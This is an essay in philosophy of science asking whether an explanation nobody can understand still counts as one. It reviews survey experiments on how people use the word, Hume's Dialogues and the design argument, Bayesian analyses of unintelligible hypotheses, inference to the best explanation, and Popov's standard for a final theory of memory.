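Both sides could accept that there are three things to look for: facts that would explain the phenomenon, a representation of those facts, which may or may not exist, and somebody who may use the representation to explain the phenomenon to someone else. Hochstein thinks these are dimensions of one thing and that every scientific explanation has all three, whereas Craver thinks they are different senses of the word "explanation". They can still agree about particular cases. For example, sea levels are rising because the planet is warming, and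 the warming would raise them even if nobody had a climate model. The model may be accurate even if a particular audience cannot follow it, and a lecture can be clear even if the model behind it is false.

The simulated voter represents the facts accurately, but nobody can use the whole representation to explain the vote. Craver can call it an explanation, though a badly overloaded one. De Regt, at least when he takes the stronger view, will not call it one until scientists can see what follows from it. Further discoveries about the voter's brain would not show which of them is using the word "explanation" correctly.

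Someone who says that a property beyond human grasp produces our judgements about the alarm and the guard offers much less. If the property exists, the judgements have an explanation in Craver's sense. But the speaker has not specified the property, and so has not explained the judgements to anyone.

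## What do scientists and laypeople count as an explanation?

Philosophers who think there can be explanations that nobody can understand often rely on an example, such as Craver's complete simulation of a nervous system, and expect readers to agree that it is an explanation. At a meeting of philosophers of mechanism in April 2011, a prominent attendee asked whether a simulation too complex for anyone to understand had to produce understanding to be an explanation. Of about forty people, one raised a hand to say that it did. Jonathan Waskan and colleagues, who reported the poll, doubted that scientists or laypeople would answer the same way.

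If they wouldn't, the example is much less convincing. Braverman and colleagues observe that philosophers assume they have learned the rules for using the word "explanation" from their contact with science. Psychologists would need to test whether they have.

### Accounts that nobody could follow

In 2012 Braverman and colleagues paid online workers in the United States to read three short stories. Each story described a scientist's account of the origin of life, colour experiences or gamma-ray bursts. In one, a gifted but little-known scientist, Dr Nikro, posts calculations on his rarely visited webpage that show how brain cells produce colour experiences. The calculations fit accepted theories and refer only to ordinary things such as membranes. Any specialist who studied them would understand how the experiences arise.

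Other versions of the stories changed how accurate the account was or who could understand it. In some, only beings with better memory and attention than ours, or only beings able to think in extra dimensions, could understand it. In others, nobody could, because the account was too complex or referred to properties too exotic for any mind to understand. Participants rated how far they agreed that the account was an explanation, from -3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

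The team received 297 completed surveys. They dropped 38 from people who had already taken part, and ignored a participant's rating of any story on which the participant got fewer than two of three comprehension questions right. That left 683 ratings. They then compared participants who had taken at least five college science courses with those who had taken fewer. The average ratings were:

| Who could understand the account | Five or more science courses | Fewer than five |
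| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialists (account accurate) | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Specialists (account possibly accurate) | 0.97 | 1.31 |
| Specialists (account later proved false) | 0.09 | -0.14 |
| Only beings with better memory and attention | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Only beings who think in extra dimensions | -0.36 | -0.24 |
| Nobody (text too complex) | -0.73 | -0.71 |
| Nobody (simulation too complex) | -0.37 | -0.61 |
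| Nobody (concepts too exotic) | -1.1 | -0.86 |

Both groups gave lower ratings to accounts that nobody could understand. But the researchers made 18 comparisons, and at the usual threshold of 5 per cent, chance would produce about one "significant" difference. They therefore counted a difference only if chance would produce a gap that large less than 0.27 per cent of the time. Among people with less science training, the differences for all three kinds of unintelligible account met this threshold. Among people with more training, only the difference for the account with exotic concepts did. Their lower ratings for the complex text narrowly missed it (0.4 per cent), and those for the complex simulation missed it by more (2.8 per cent).

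This weakens the survey as a test of the philosophers' example. A simulated nervous system is unintelligible only because it has too many parts, and the same is true of a large trained network. Braverman and colleagues suggest that people with science training find complexity less daunting than concepts no mind can form, because they know how many techniques scientists have for analysing and visualising complex systems. If that is right, such people might accept a trained network as an explanation but reject an account that uses concepts nobody can grasp.

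However, the survey doesn't show that they treat the two cases differently. Their average ratings for the complex text and the exotic one differ by 0.37 points. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, because there were 22 ratings of one and 30 of the other, and the answers varied widely. The simulation result is also very uncertain. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true drop, compared with an accurate account that specialists understand, could be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.2 points. People with less training lowered their ratings by 1.9 points, which is within that range, so the two groups may not differ.

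These averages also don't clearly show a strict requirement. If everyone thought an explanation must be intelligible, the accounts nobody could understand should have scored close to -3. Instead they scored a little below neutral, and the wide spread of answers means that people disagreed. But the philosophers' argument depends on people agreeing that the simulation is an explanation, and these participants did not agree on that.

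The survey also tested whether an explanation has to be true. When an account turned out to be false, people with less training lowered their ratings by 1.4 points, a statistically significant drop, while people with more training lowered theirs by 0.7 points, which was not significant. Braverman and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that scientists do not require explanations to be accurate. The evidence is weak because, with only 26 and 22 ratings to compare, the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

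### Does somebody have to understand it?

Braverman and colleagues had proposed that an explanation only needs to be *capable* of making something intelligible. Some of their results hinted at a stronger requirement, that someone must actually gain understanding from it. People with less training gave low ratings to accounts that only enhanced beings could follow, perhaps because nobody in those stories had understood anything.

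In 2014 Waskan and four colleagues, all of whom had worked on the earlier survey, tested this possibility in experiments that Lombrozo describes in *Explanation*. In the first, online participants read about a scientist's model of how gamma-ray bursts arise. In the Intelligible condition, the model enabled the scientist to understand the bursts. In the Potentially Intelligible condition, nobody understood them yet, but a competent scientist who studied the model could. In the Never Intelligible condition, the model was so complex that nobody could ever understand it, though it had other virtues, such as predicting the bursts. Participants agreed significantly more that the model was an explanation in the Intelligible condition than in either of the others.

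In the second, less direct experiment, participants read what looked like a popular science article about a Dr Brown, whose computer model simulated the bursts. The article never called the model an explanation. Later, participants saw a sentence saying that Dr Brown's paper and model "provide an explanation" for the bursts. According to Lombrozo, they had to say whether the sentence had appeared in the article. The team expected people who had thought of the model as an explanation to falsely remember reading that it was one. More than 80 per cent did so in the Intelligible condition, against roughly 50 per cent in each of the other two. When the team repeated the experiment with practising scientists, fewer made the mistake overall, but the pattern was the same.

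Waskan and colleagues concluded that both scientists and laypeople count something as an explanation only if it actually makes its target intelligible to someone, though not necessarily to the person judging. Most people accept that science has produced many explanations they could not follow themselves, and the researchers hypothesized that these count because specialists can follow them.

Suppose Dr Brown's model sits on a server for a year before an astronomer works out what it shows about the bursts. Under this requirement, the model would become an explanation on the day the astronomer succeeded, although nothing in it had changed. It seems more natural to say that the astronomer discovered an explanation that was already there.

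The experiments may not support such a strong requirement. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2018) point out in *Explanation classification depends on understanding* that in the Intelligible version of the article, Dr Brown understood the bursts because he had found large-scale patterns in his simulations. In the Potentially Intelligible version, nobody had found such patterns yet, though it was "only a matter of time". Participants may have wanted an explanation to identify such patterns, whether or not anyone understood them.

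Some participants may also have misunderstood the Potentially Intelligible condition. In the first experiment, only 58 per cent of the people in that condition said the model was simple enough for other scientists to use it to understand the bursts, and 27 per cent said it was too complex. The latter group took the model to be much like the one in the Never Intelligible condition, which would make the two conditions look more alike than they should. In the second experiment, about half of the participants who read that nobody would ever understand the model still remembered it as an explanation. Some may have been guessing, but we would not expect this result if everyone required an explanation to be intelligible.

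### The chairman and the vice-president

To avoid complicated models whose contents participants would have to imagine, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo based their experiments on the side-effect effect, which the philosopher Joshua Knobe reported in 2003. In his study, a businessman starts a profitable programme knowing that it will affect the environment, which he doesn't care about. People say he harmed the environment intentionally if the effect is bad, but do not say he helped it intentionally if the effect is good. Other researchers found that people are also more willing to say he *knew* about a bad side effect than a good one, and that these judgments depend on whether he broke a rule or standard, not on whether he did something immoral.

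Psychologists disagree about why this happens. One suggestion is that people learn more about someone's mind when he breaks a rule, because he must have had a strong reason to break it. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo therefore used the effect as a sign that a judgement depends on what people think is in someone's mind. If breaking a rule also makes people more willing to say that someone gave an explanation, that judgement may also depend on what they think is in his mind.

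In a typical story, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and will also increase carbon emissions by 25 per cent. The programme breaks the industry standard in one version of the story, where the limit is a 5 per cent increase, and meets it in the other, where the limit is 45 per cent. In both versions, the chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and goes ahead.

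In the first experiment, 209 participants were more willing to say that the chairman understood the side effect when the programme broke a standard. In the second, 292 participants also judged, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether the vice-president had offered the chairman an explanation of why the side effect would happen. The average was 5.80 when the programme broke a standard and 5.46 when it did not, although the vice-president described the mechanism in the same way. In the same two cases, the average ratings of the chairman's understanding were 5.30 and 4.66. A follow-up with 1,253 participants found a similar gap in the explanation ratings.

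To check that breaking a standard did not simply raise every rating, the researchers also asked how likely it was that a faulty audio recorder in the next room had captured the conversation. The rise in those ratings, from 4.19 to 4.39, was not significant. But answers about the recorder varied less than answers about the explanation, and relative to that variation the two increases were nearly the same size (0.18 and 0.22 standard deviations). So the second experiment gives only weak evidence that judgements about explanations depend on judgements about minds.

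The third experiment is more convincing because it did not rely on the side-effect effect. The researchers told 382 participants whether the vice-president understood why the programme would harm the environment, and whether the chairman did after listening to him. Both men were confident that emissions would rise by 25 per cent in every version. Participants then rated whether the vice-president had offered an explanation:

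| | Chairman understood | Chairman did not understand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vice-president understood | 5.70 | 4.78 |
| Vice-president did not understand | 3.93 | 3.08 |

Whether the programme broke the standard made no significant difference overall once participants knew who understood what. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo conclude that understanding is the state of mind that matters for explanation.

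The speaker's understanding mattered more than the listener's, which the researchers did not expect. On Wilkenfeld's own theory, the audience's understanding determines whether someone has explained something. When the vice-president, who was speaking, understood, the average rating rose by 1.8 points. When the chairman, who was listening, understood, it rose by only 0.9. When only the chairman understood, participants were almost exactly neutral about whether the vice-president had offered an explanation.

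A theorist who admits to not understanding their own theory is like that vice-president. But the experiment asked about what the vice-president did, which we can judge differently from what he said. For example, if a nurse reads a surgeon's note aloud to a patient without understanding it, we may hesitate to say that the nurse explained the operation, even if the note explains it well.

Defenders of objective explanation already accept that explaining something to a person involves that person's mind, so Waskan and colleagues asked whether a model was an explanation rather than whether anyone had explained anything. In their follow-up, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo asked some participants whether what the vice-president said "amounted to" an explanation, and breaking the standard had a similar effect with this wording. But they did not use that wording in the third experiment, so we don't know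 whether the speaker's lack of understanding would matter as much if people were judging only his words.

### Is understanding part of explanation, or a sign of it?

Even if people are more willing to call something an explanation when it produces understanding, they may not think that explanations *have* to produce it. They may treat understanding as evidence that an explanation is good or correct. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, says that scientists and laypeople use the sense of understanding in this way. If a chairman hears a description of a mechanism and still has no idea why the programme will cause harm, it is reasonable to guess that the description left something out.

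Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo think their results count against this possibility. In their second experiment, a statistical analysis suggested that breaking a standard affected judgements of understanding, which in turn affected judgements of explanation. The analysis did not find a significant effect in the opposite direction. But people who used understanding as evidence would also judge first whether the chairman understood, and then infer whether he had received an explanation, so the analysis cannot rule out Trout's view.

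Participants in the third experiment were told that the vice-president gave only a "brief description" of the mechanism, so they had to guess how good the description was. A better test would show participants a complete and correct explanation, then tell them that a listener failed to follow it because he was tired. If understanding is only evidence of an explanation's quality, his failure should hardly affect their ratings, because they would learn nothing new about the explanation.

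### Can surveys tell us what explanation is?

Most of the participants in these studies were paid online workers, and taking five college science courses does not make someone a scientist. Waskan and colleagues partly addressed this problem by testing practising scientists. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo describe much of their work as a conceptual replication of that study, meaning that they tested the same idea with different methods. But they also recruited online workers and used stories about everyday explanations, so they did not check the result for scientists.

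The stories may also have suggested the answers. Braverman and colleagues warned participants that they would face comprehension questions, some of which were about whether the account was accurate or intelligible. If participants read that nobody will ever understand a theory and know they may be asked about this, they could reasonably conclude that the researchers think intelligibility matters. This is less of a problem for the experiment about Dr Brown, because participants never had to say directly what they thought an explanation was.

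Another method is to look at what scientists write in their papers. In *Explanation in Science*, Overton used text mining on 781 articles from one year of the journal *Science*. According to Lombrozo, more than 45 per cent contained "explain" or a close variant, a much higher rate than in samples of English literature and news. Overton also examined 25 uses of the word closely and found that scientists often cited a feature of a model to explain a feature of some kind of thing. So scientists do describe models as explaining things, but this doesn't tell us whether they would say the same of a model that nobody could understand, since they presumably publish few such models.

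A more basic objection is that how people use a word may not tell us much about the thing it refers to. People used to call whales fish, but a survey would not have shown that whales were fish. Tonkin (2024) asks in *Can There Be a Good Scientific Explanation That Nobody Understands?* how seriously philosophers should take data of this sort. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo accept that their results cannot show how we *ought* to classify explanations. But they argue that philosophers who ignore ordinary usage risk describing a different concept from the one they set out to explain. They add that if ordinary judgements are biased, philosophers should know, because they may share the bias.

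The surveys count against one argument for objective explanation, because that argument appeals to usage. A philosopher who says "we would all call this simulation an explanation" is making a claim about what people would say, and that claim appears to be false. The surveys do not affect Craver's argument about Jon's lecture on black holes, because the lecture would fail to explain the action potential however many people called it an explanation.

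These studies also didn't ask whether facts can explain things. In Tonkin's example, a faulty battery explains why a car won't start, even if nobody knows about the fault. Participants could agree with this and still deny that a simulation nobody understands is an explanation. Researchers would have to ask about cases like the battery, as well as simulations, to find out whether ordinary speakers share Craver's view that explanations are facts.

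## Does failing to understand a hypothesis count against it?

A person can accept that a theory nobody understands might be an explanation and still doubt that it is true, and many would give the lack of understanding as their reason. Whether that is a good reason depends on what they fail to understand and on whether they would probably understand the theory if it were true.

### Cleanthes and the Mystics

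David Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, published posthumously in 1779, has three main speakers. Demea, an orthodox believer, holds that God's nature is beyond human comprehension. Cleanthes infers from the order in nature that a mind something like ours designed it. Philo is a sceptic.

In Part IV, Cleanthes asks Demea how "Mystics" like him differ from sceptics or atheists who think the first cause of everything is unknown and unintelligible. Both sides believe in a first cause that they cannot describe. Demea calls it God, but Cleanthes wonders why a name without any meaning should matter so much. He readily allows that God has many powers we cannot comprehend, and asks only that the ideas we do have be correct as far as they go.

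Demea replies that a human mind is a succession of separate thoughts and feelings, whereas God is perfectly simple and never changes. Cleanthes answers that a mind without distinct and successive thoughts has no reason, will or love, and so is not a mind. He therefore objects that Demea's hypothesis has no content if Demea tells us nothing about God, and is incoherent if Demea tells us that God is a perfectly simple, unchanging mind.

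The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* reports that, on the most popular view, Hume's spokesman is Philo rather than Cleanthes. Philo attacks Cleanthes in turn. If the order in the material world needs a cause, Philo says, so does the order among the ideas in the mind that planned it. We could keep looking for causes forever, or we could stop at the divine mind, but then we might as well have stopped at the material world. Philo compares Cleanthes to the followers of Aristotle who said that bread nourished by its "nutritive faculty" but knew no more about bread than people who admitted their ignorance.

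### Explaining something with a cause that is itself unexplained

Richard Dawkins revived Philo's argument in *The God Delusion* (2006), objecting that a designer raises the larger problem of who designed the designer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Gage quotes in *Is the God Hypothesis improbable?*, said the argument was as devastating as when Philo used it against Cleanthes.

The philosopher William Lane Craig replies in *Dawkins' Delusion* that we can recognise an explanation as the best one without having "an explanation of the explanation". If archaeologists dig up things that look like arrowheads and pottery, they can infer that people made them, even if they have no idea who the people were or where they came from. If every explanation first needed an explanation of its own, we would face an infinite regress and could never explain anything. Cleanthes likewise tells Philo that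 in ordinary life nobody rejects a cause because they cannot name its cause.

Lipton argues in *What Good Is an Explanation?* that a fact can explain something even if we don't understand why the fact itself is true. For example, the same side of the moon always faces the earth because the moon takes exactly as long to spin once as it does to orbit the earth once. If a child then asks why the two periods are equal, a parent who can't answer has still explained why we see only one side. Lipton uses this point to test philosophical accounts of understanding. An account fails, for example, if it holds both that only familiar things can explain and that whatever is familiar is already understood, because it then implies that only things we already understand can explain.

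Philo replies that scientists may explain particular effects by more general causes that remain a mystery, but have never thought it satisfactory to explain a particular effect by a particular cause that is just as puzzling. This rule seems too strict. The unknown makers of the arrowheads are a particular cause, and the archaeologists may find them at least as puzzling as the arrowheads, but nobody would tell the archaeologists to withdraw their conclusion.

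The archaeologists can conclude that people made the objects because they know a great deal about people. People hunt and cut up meat, so there may be animal bones and flakes of stone nearby. If one archaeologist said instead that the maker was something no human could form any idea of, she would not know what else to look for. Her difficulty is that she has not said what the maker is. She also can't explain where it came from, but neither can her colleagues explain where their makers came from.

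Craig's reply therefore helps people who do not know why their explanans holds, but not those who, like Demea, do not know what it is. Cleanthes seems to have seen this, because he insists on a mind that resembles the human one, "for I know of no other". Craig is in the same position. He describes God as a bodiless, self-conscious mind that reasons and makes choices, and in a footnote he declines to endorse the stronger doctrine of simplicity that he attributes to Aquinas. One can dispute whether such a mind exists, or whether it would be as simple as Craig claims, but he has described it in outline.

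### An example with ten outcomes

Probability shows what a hypothesis loses when nobody can say what it is. Suppose that a psychologist reads ten words to a volunteer and asks for the first one that comes back to her. She names the tenth. There were ten possible outcomes, and the psychologist is considering three hypotheses. (All the numbers here are invented.)

The recency hypothesis is that the last word is the easiest to retrieve, because no later word has interfered with it. It gives the tenth word a probability of 0.8 and divides the remaining 0.2 equally among the other nine. The chance hypothesis gives every word 0.1. The third hypothesis attributes the choice of word to some property of the brain that no human can grasp. Someone who knows only this has no reason to expect one word more than another, so she must also give each word 0.1.

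After hearing the answer, she might give the tenth word a higher probability and say that the property evidently favours tenth words. But she would have said the same about the fourth word if the volunteer had named it. To give 0.8 to whichever word came up, her hypothesis would have to give 0.8 to all ten. Those probabilities would add up to 8, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 1.

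The probability that a hypothesis gives to what we observed is its likelihood. To find how probable each hypothesis is now, we multiply its earlier probability by its likelihood, then divide by the total for all three:

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Likelihood | Product | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recency | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 67% |
| Unknowable property | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 17% |
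| Chance | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 17% |

The unknowable property is still as probable as chance, as it was at the start. The recency hypothesis began half as probable as either and is now four times as probable. Its prediction could have failed. If the volunteer had named the fourth word, the probability of recency would have fallen from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent, and the unknowable property and chance would each have risen to 47 per cent.

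This does not show that there is no such property. If there is one, it may have made the tenth word certain. The probability of 0.1 is what we should assign when we know only that some unknowable property is at work. If we also had reason to think that it favoured the second half of the list, we could give each of those five words a probability of up to 0.2, twice what chance gives them. Cleanthes was therefore right to ask for ideas that are correct, even if they are incomplete.

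It also doesn't matter how mysterious the property is, as long as somebody states its effects in advance. A person who said before the test that an incomprehensible power usually brings back tenth words would have made a definite prediction and would deserve credit for it. The trouble with "nutritive faculties" was that philosophers inferred them from what had already happened.

Suppose a trained network replaces the recency hypothesis. The psychologist gives it the list, and it computes a probability of 0.8 for the tenth word, but nobody can follow how. If the network also starts at 0.2, every number in the table stays the same, because the likelihood depends on the probability the network computes, whether or not anyone understands the network. So opacity doesn't lower a model's likelihood, while a hypothesis that is unintelligible because it has no definite content has a much lower likelihood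 as a result.

But the psychologist must not adjust the network after hearing the answer. Suppose it has a dial with ten settings, each of which gives a different word a probability of 0.8 and divides the rest equally among the other nine. The tenth word then gets 0.8 on one setting and about 0.022 on each of the others. If she has no reason beforehand to prefer any setting, the tenth word's average probability is 0.1, so turning the dial to fit the answer leaves the network no better supported than the unknowable property.

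She might also give the network a lower probability to begin with, perhaps because it has so many weights that could have been different. But she would then be objecting to its complexity, and she could do so even if a colleague with an exceptional memory understood the network perfectly.

### When failure to understand is evidence

So far, failure to understand a theory has not itself counted as evidence, but it could. Suppose specialists spend a year on a new theory and cannot make sense of it. Whether their failure is evidence about the theory, and how strong, depends on how probable that failure would be if the theory were true, compared with if it were false.

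In some fields, experts usually grasp a true theory when somebody shows it to them. Mathematicians can generally follow a correct proof if they have enough time, while a faulty proof often contains a step that nobody can follow because it doesn't work. In other fields, the experts might usually fail. A full account of how billions of neurons produce one remark might defeat everyone who read it, even if it were right. The following figures, again invented, start from a theory that is as likely to be true as false:

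| | Experts usually grasp true theories | Experts usually do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of failure if the theory is true | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of failure if it is false | 60% | 95% |
| Probability that it is true, before the failure | 50% | 50% |
| Probability that it is true, after the failure | 14% | 49% |

Experts' failure to understand a theory is strong evidence against it in the first field but almost no evidence in the second, where they would probably have failed even if it were true.

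The second row of figures is as important as the first, and people tend to forget it. Some false theories, such as phlogiston, are easy to understand, and a theorist who invents an account to satisfy an audience will usually invent one it can follow. If experts failed to grasp 90 per cent of true theories but only 30 per cent of false ones, their failure to grasp this theory would raise its probability from 50 to 75 per cent. It would be rash to rely on this, because anyone can produce unlimited gibberish, and the share of false theories that experts fail to grasp depends on which ones reach them.

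The philosopher Stephen Wykstra proposed a related condition in 1984, also in a dispute about God. William Rowe had argued that some suffering, such as that of a fawn burned in a forest fire, serves no good that we can see, and so probably serves none. Wykstra replied that failing to see something is evidence that it is absent only if we would probably see it if it were there. If I look round a kitchen and see no dog, there is probably no dog, but there may still be ants that I missed.

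A theory that experts cannot follow meets Wykstra's condition in the first field but not in the second. The condition is a good guide to when a failure to understand counts heavily against a theory, but it is a little too strict as a rule about evidence. A failure counts to some degree whenever it is more likely if the theory is false than if it is true. Suppose that experts grasp 40 per cent of true theories and only 5 per cent of false ones. They would probably not grasp this theory even if it were true, but their failure would still lower its probability from 50 to 39 per cent, because they would have been even less likely to grasp it if it were false.

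The unknowable property of the brain is a special case because nobody will understand it whether or not it exists. Its supporters are therefore right that our failure to understand it isn't evidence against it, but it isn't evidence for it either. Their hypothesis does badly because it gives low probabilities to what we observe.

To use this method on a real theory, we would have to know which kind of field it belongs to. We might look at how often specialists understood theories that later proved correct, or consider whether human minds have limits that would prevent us from understanding the truth.

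### Lovely and likely explanations

Some philosophers think there is a more general link between understanding and truth. Scientists often infer whatever would best explain their evidence, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation. Lipton's *Inference to the Best Explanation* (2000) distinguishes the likeliest explanation, which is most probably correct, from the loveliest, which would provide the most understanding if it were correct. For example, the explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely but not at all lovely.

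If "best" meant likeliest, advice to infer the best explanation would be useless, like telling a cook that great chefs prepare the tastiest meals. Lipton therefore claims that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. He lists scope, precision, information about mechanisms, unification and simplicity among the things that may make an explanation lovely. In a 2004 book, quoted in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism* (Elliott, 2021), he says that, according to inference to the best explanation, the explanation that would give the deepest understanding is "likeliest to be true". This claim is stronger because it is about what is likely, whereas his 2000 chapter is about what scientists judge to be likely, which psychologists and historians could check.

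One objection is that nothing guarantees that the true account of memory, say, is the one that would give us the most understanding. Lipton named this objection after Voltaire, whose Dr Pangloss believes that we live in the best of all possible worlds. He named a second objection after Margaret Hungerford, the novelist who wrote that beauty is in the eye of the beholder. If different people find different explanations lovely, loveliness can hardly be a guide to a truth that is the same for everyone.

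The objections are more serious for some kinds of loveliness than for others. An explanation that makes precise predictions gives a high probability to a few outcomes, so it gains more support when one of them occurs, as recency did. This is true whether or not the world tends to favor lovely explanations. Scope helps in a similar way, because an explanation of many different observations has more chances to fail. But if an explanation is lovely because people can picture it easily, or because it resembles something they already know, we need a separate reason to think that this makes it more likely to be true.

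Critics of inference to the best explanation can therefore say that probabilities alone determine how well evidence supports a hypothesis. The philosopher Marc Lange disagrees, using the rivalry between the Ptolemaic and Copernican models of the heavens. Both models had to account for facts such as Venus never appearing far from the sun in the sky. Copernicus could explain this easily, because Venus's orbit lies inside ours. In Ptolemy's system the planet's circles could have carried it anywhere, so astronomers had to tie its motion to the sun's to match what they saw. Lange thinks we leave something out if we say only that Ptolemy's general scheme gave the observation a lower probability. In his view, this description treats differently some cases in which explanatory considerations give the same support, and it gives no weight to the quality of an explanation in itself. Even if he is right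 that explanatory quality counts as evidence, that quality may not depend on how easily people can grasp the explanation.

People do seem to reason the way Lipton described. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva, in *Causal Explanation*, review an experiment Lombrozo published in 2007, in which participants diagnosed illnesses on an alien planet. A patient had two symptoms. One disease could have caused both, or two diseases could have caused one each. Many participants chose the single disease even when information about how common the diseases were made the pair more probable. They stopped preferring the simpler diagnosis when the researchers told them outright that the complex one was most likely true.

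In later work, Lombrozo and Michael Pacer found that when people count the causes in an explanation, they count only those that are themselves unexplained. Suppose that one doctor blames a patient's symptoms on pneumonia and a cancer, while another blames them on pneumonia, a cancer and an HIV infection that contributed to both. The second doctor names more causes but leaves only one unexplained, and people favour explanations like hers more than the frequencies justify. So people do seem to count each unexplained cause against an explanation, even though such a cause can explain perfectly well.

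Igor Douven and Jonah Schupbach used a task whose right answer could be calculated. They tossed a coin to choose between two urns, one with 30 black balls and 10 white, the other with 15 black and 25 white, and then drew ten balls from the chosen urn. A black ball is twice as probable from the first urn (0.75 against 0.375), so after one black ball the chance that the first urn was chosen is two in three. After each draw, participants rated how well each urn explained the draws so far and estimated how probable each urn was. Their ratings of the explanations helped predict their estimates, even after the researchers accounted for the correct probabilities. This supports Lipton's claim about how people judge, but it does not suggest that relying on explanations makes their judgments better. The coin toss and the draws already determined the right answer, so any further influence could only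 move people away from it or correct some other mistake.

### Feeling that one understands

All of this assumes that people know when they understand something, and often they don't. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how everyday things work in much more detail than they do. In experiments, participants rate their understanding of a device such as a zipper, write out how it works in as much detail as they can, and then rate their understanding again. The second rating is usually lower.

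Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) note in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that the illusion is not just general overconfidence, because people do not show it for some kinds of knowledge, such as the names of capital cities. People may mistake knowing what an object does for knowing how it works, or may notice its visible parts and forget the hidden ones. They may even mistake being able to look up the answer on a phone for knowing it.

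In their first experiment, Meyers and colleagues asked 240 people online to rate their understanding of six devices from 1 to 7. Each person then tried to explain one of the devices and rated all six again. Ratings of the device they had tried to explain fell by an average of about 0.3 of a standard deviation, a clear but modest effect (*t* = 4.62; chance would produce such a drop less than once in a thousand times). More surprisingly, people also lowered their ratings of the five devices they had not tried to explain (*t* = 10.53). An average over five devices is less noisy than a single rating, so the larger *t* does not mean that those ratings fell further.

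People often give lower ratings the second time they answer a question, whatever they do in between, and the first experiment had no control group to rule this out. In the later experiments, a control group copied out a passage of text instead of explaining anything. Meyers and colleagues still found that trying to explain one thing led people to report knowing less about others. For example, after struggling to explain how a zipper works, people were less sure that they understood how snow forms.

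A person who finds a theory satisfying may not understand it, so the satisfaction is poor evidence that the theory makes sense, let alone that it is true. But a person who reports *not* understanding a theory may also be reporting something other than a lack of understanding, since writing about zippers did not change what anyone knew about snow. If we want to count a failure to understand as evidence, we should test people's understanding, as Ylikoski's view suggests, instead of asking how well they feel they understand. However, these studies tested ordinary people on household devices, and scientists may be better judges of theories in their own field.

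Trout attributes scientists' misleading feelings of understanding partly to hindsight bias and overconfidence. Hindsight bias is the tendency to exaggerate how predictable an event was once we know it happened. When the volunteer names the tenth word, her choice seems obvious because the last word would be freshest in her mind. If she had named the first word, that would have seemed just as obvious because she had had the longest time to rehearse it. A psychologist who has both explanations available will feel that she understands either result. Overconfidence makes this worse, since the psychologist is likely to be surer of her explanation than her record of predictions justifies. She could protect herself by writing down, before the test, which word she expects and how confident she is.

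### How would psychologists recognise the true theory of memory?

An interviewer once asked the memory researcher Endel Tulving whether brain scientists must be able to test a theory of memory. He said yes, but that it might be even better to demand a theory stated so that "the Almighty himself could pass judgment on" it (reproduced in Mind Hacks, *Heavenly theories of memory*, 2006). Such a theory would have to be definite enough to be right or wrong, and the claim that "something unknowable does it" contains very little that could be either.

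Popov (2023), in *If God Handed Us the Ground-Truth Theory of Memory*, asks how psychologists would know that a theory of memory was true if God gave them the true one. The theory is true by stipulation, but the psychologists would still have to find that out, so its truth is separate from their reasons for believing it.

Popov takes his standard from Newton. In 1846 the French mathematician Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law of gravitation and the irregular motion of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet, and an astronomer in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of it. Popov stresses that the masses and distances in Newton's law come from independent measurements, whereas psychologists usually estimate a memory model's settings afresh for each task. He compares this to using one mass for the earth to calculate its path round the sun and another to calculate the moon's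 path round the earth. Popov admits that his own models have the same fault.

He therefore proposes a "Principle of Completeness". Psychologists will be convinced that a model is the final theory of memory when it can precisely predict what individual people will do in any new memory task. Researchers may not refit the model to the new task, and may only calibrate it to each person beforehand using a standard set of tests. Someone with a language exam next Friday could then find out how many times to study each word, and on which days.

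Existing models are a long way from this, but psychologists can already run tests of the same kind. Klaus Oberauer and colleagues designed a new task to test a model of how people recall lists in order, and predicted the results using its usual settings. The predictions were wrong. Popov reports that the researchers acknowledged they could have changed the settings to shrink the predicted effect, but counted the result against the model instead.

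The Principle of Completeness does not require anyone to understand the theory. If God handed over a list of several billion weights, and the network they defined passed every test, psychologists would have to accept it as the final theory under the principle. Popov would be unhappy with that, since he says that he is not recommending black boxes, that he finds "no intellectual satisfaction" in theories that give no understanding of mechanisms, and that precise prediction is not sufficient for a good explanation. He could add a requirement that psychologists must be able to follow the mechanism. But the true theory might fail this requirement, if the real mechanism of memory is too complicated for them to follow. The requirement would then be a bad way to recognise the true theory, even if it reasonably describes what psychologists want.

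Some of Popov's readers have objected that a theory which met his standard might be as complicated as memory itself and so explain nothing. He answers that physics looks simple only because physicists have already found the building blocks. In 1889 Lord Kelvin, who had to abandon his own theory of the atom, said that he could not even imagine what would lead to a comprehensive theory of matter, but was sure that one day it would seem like common sense. Popov thinks that Kelvin was right, and that the standard model of particle physics now seems "plain and simple". Kelvin's example shows that people can come to understand what once baffled a leading physicist. It does not show that psychologists would come to understand the theory God gave them, but they could start testing its predictions immediately.

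## Have theories that their makers could not make intelligible turned out right?

How much we should doubt a theory because we don't understand it depends partly on how such theories have done in the past. People who think a lack of understanding is little reason for doubt usually cite Newton's theory of gravity and quantum mechanics. Their opponents can cite theories that few people now remember, such as the theory that a non-material agent directs the growth of embryos.

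### What the critics of gravity could not understand

In the late seventeenth century, most leading natural philosophers thought the world worked like a machine whose parts move one another only by contact. Chomsky says in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014) that this "mechanical philosophy" provided the period's test of intelligibility. Galileo, for example, held that a theory is intelligible only if we can build a device that copies what it describes.

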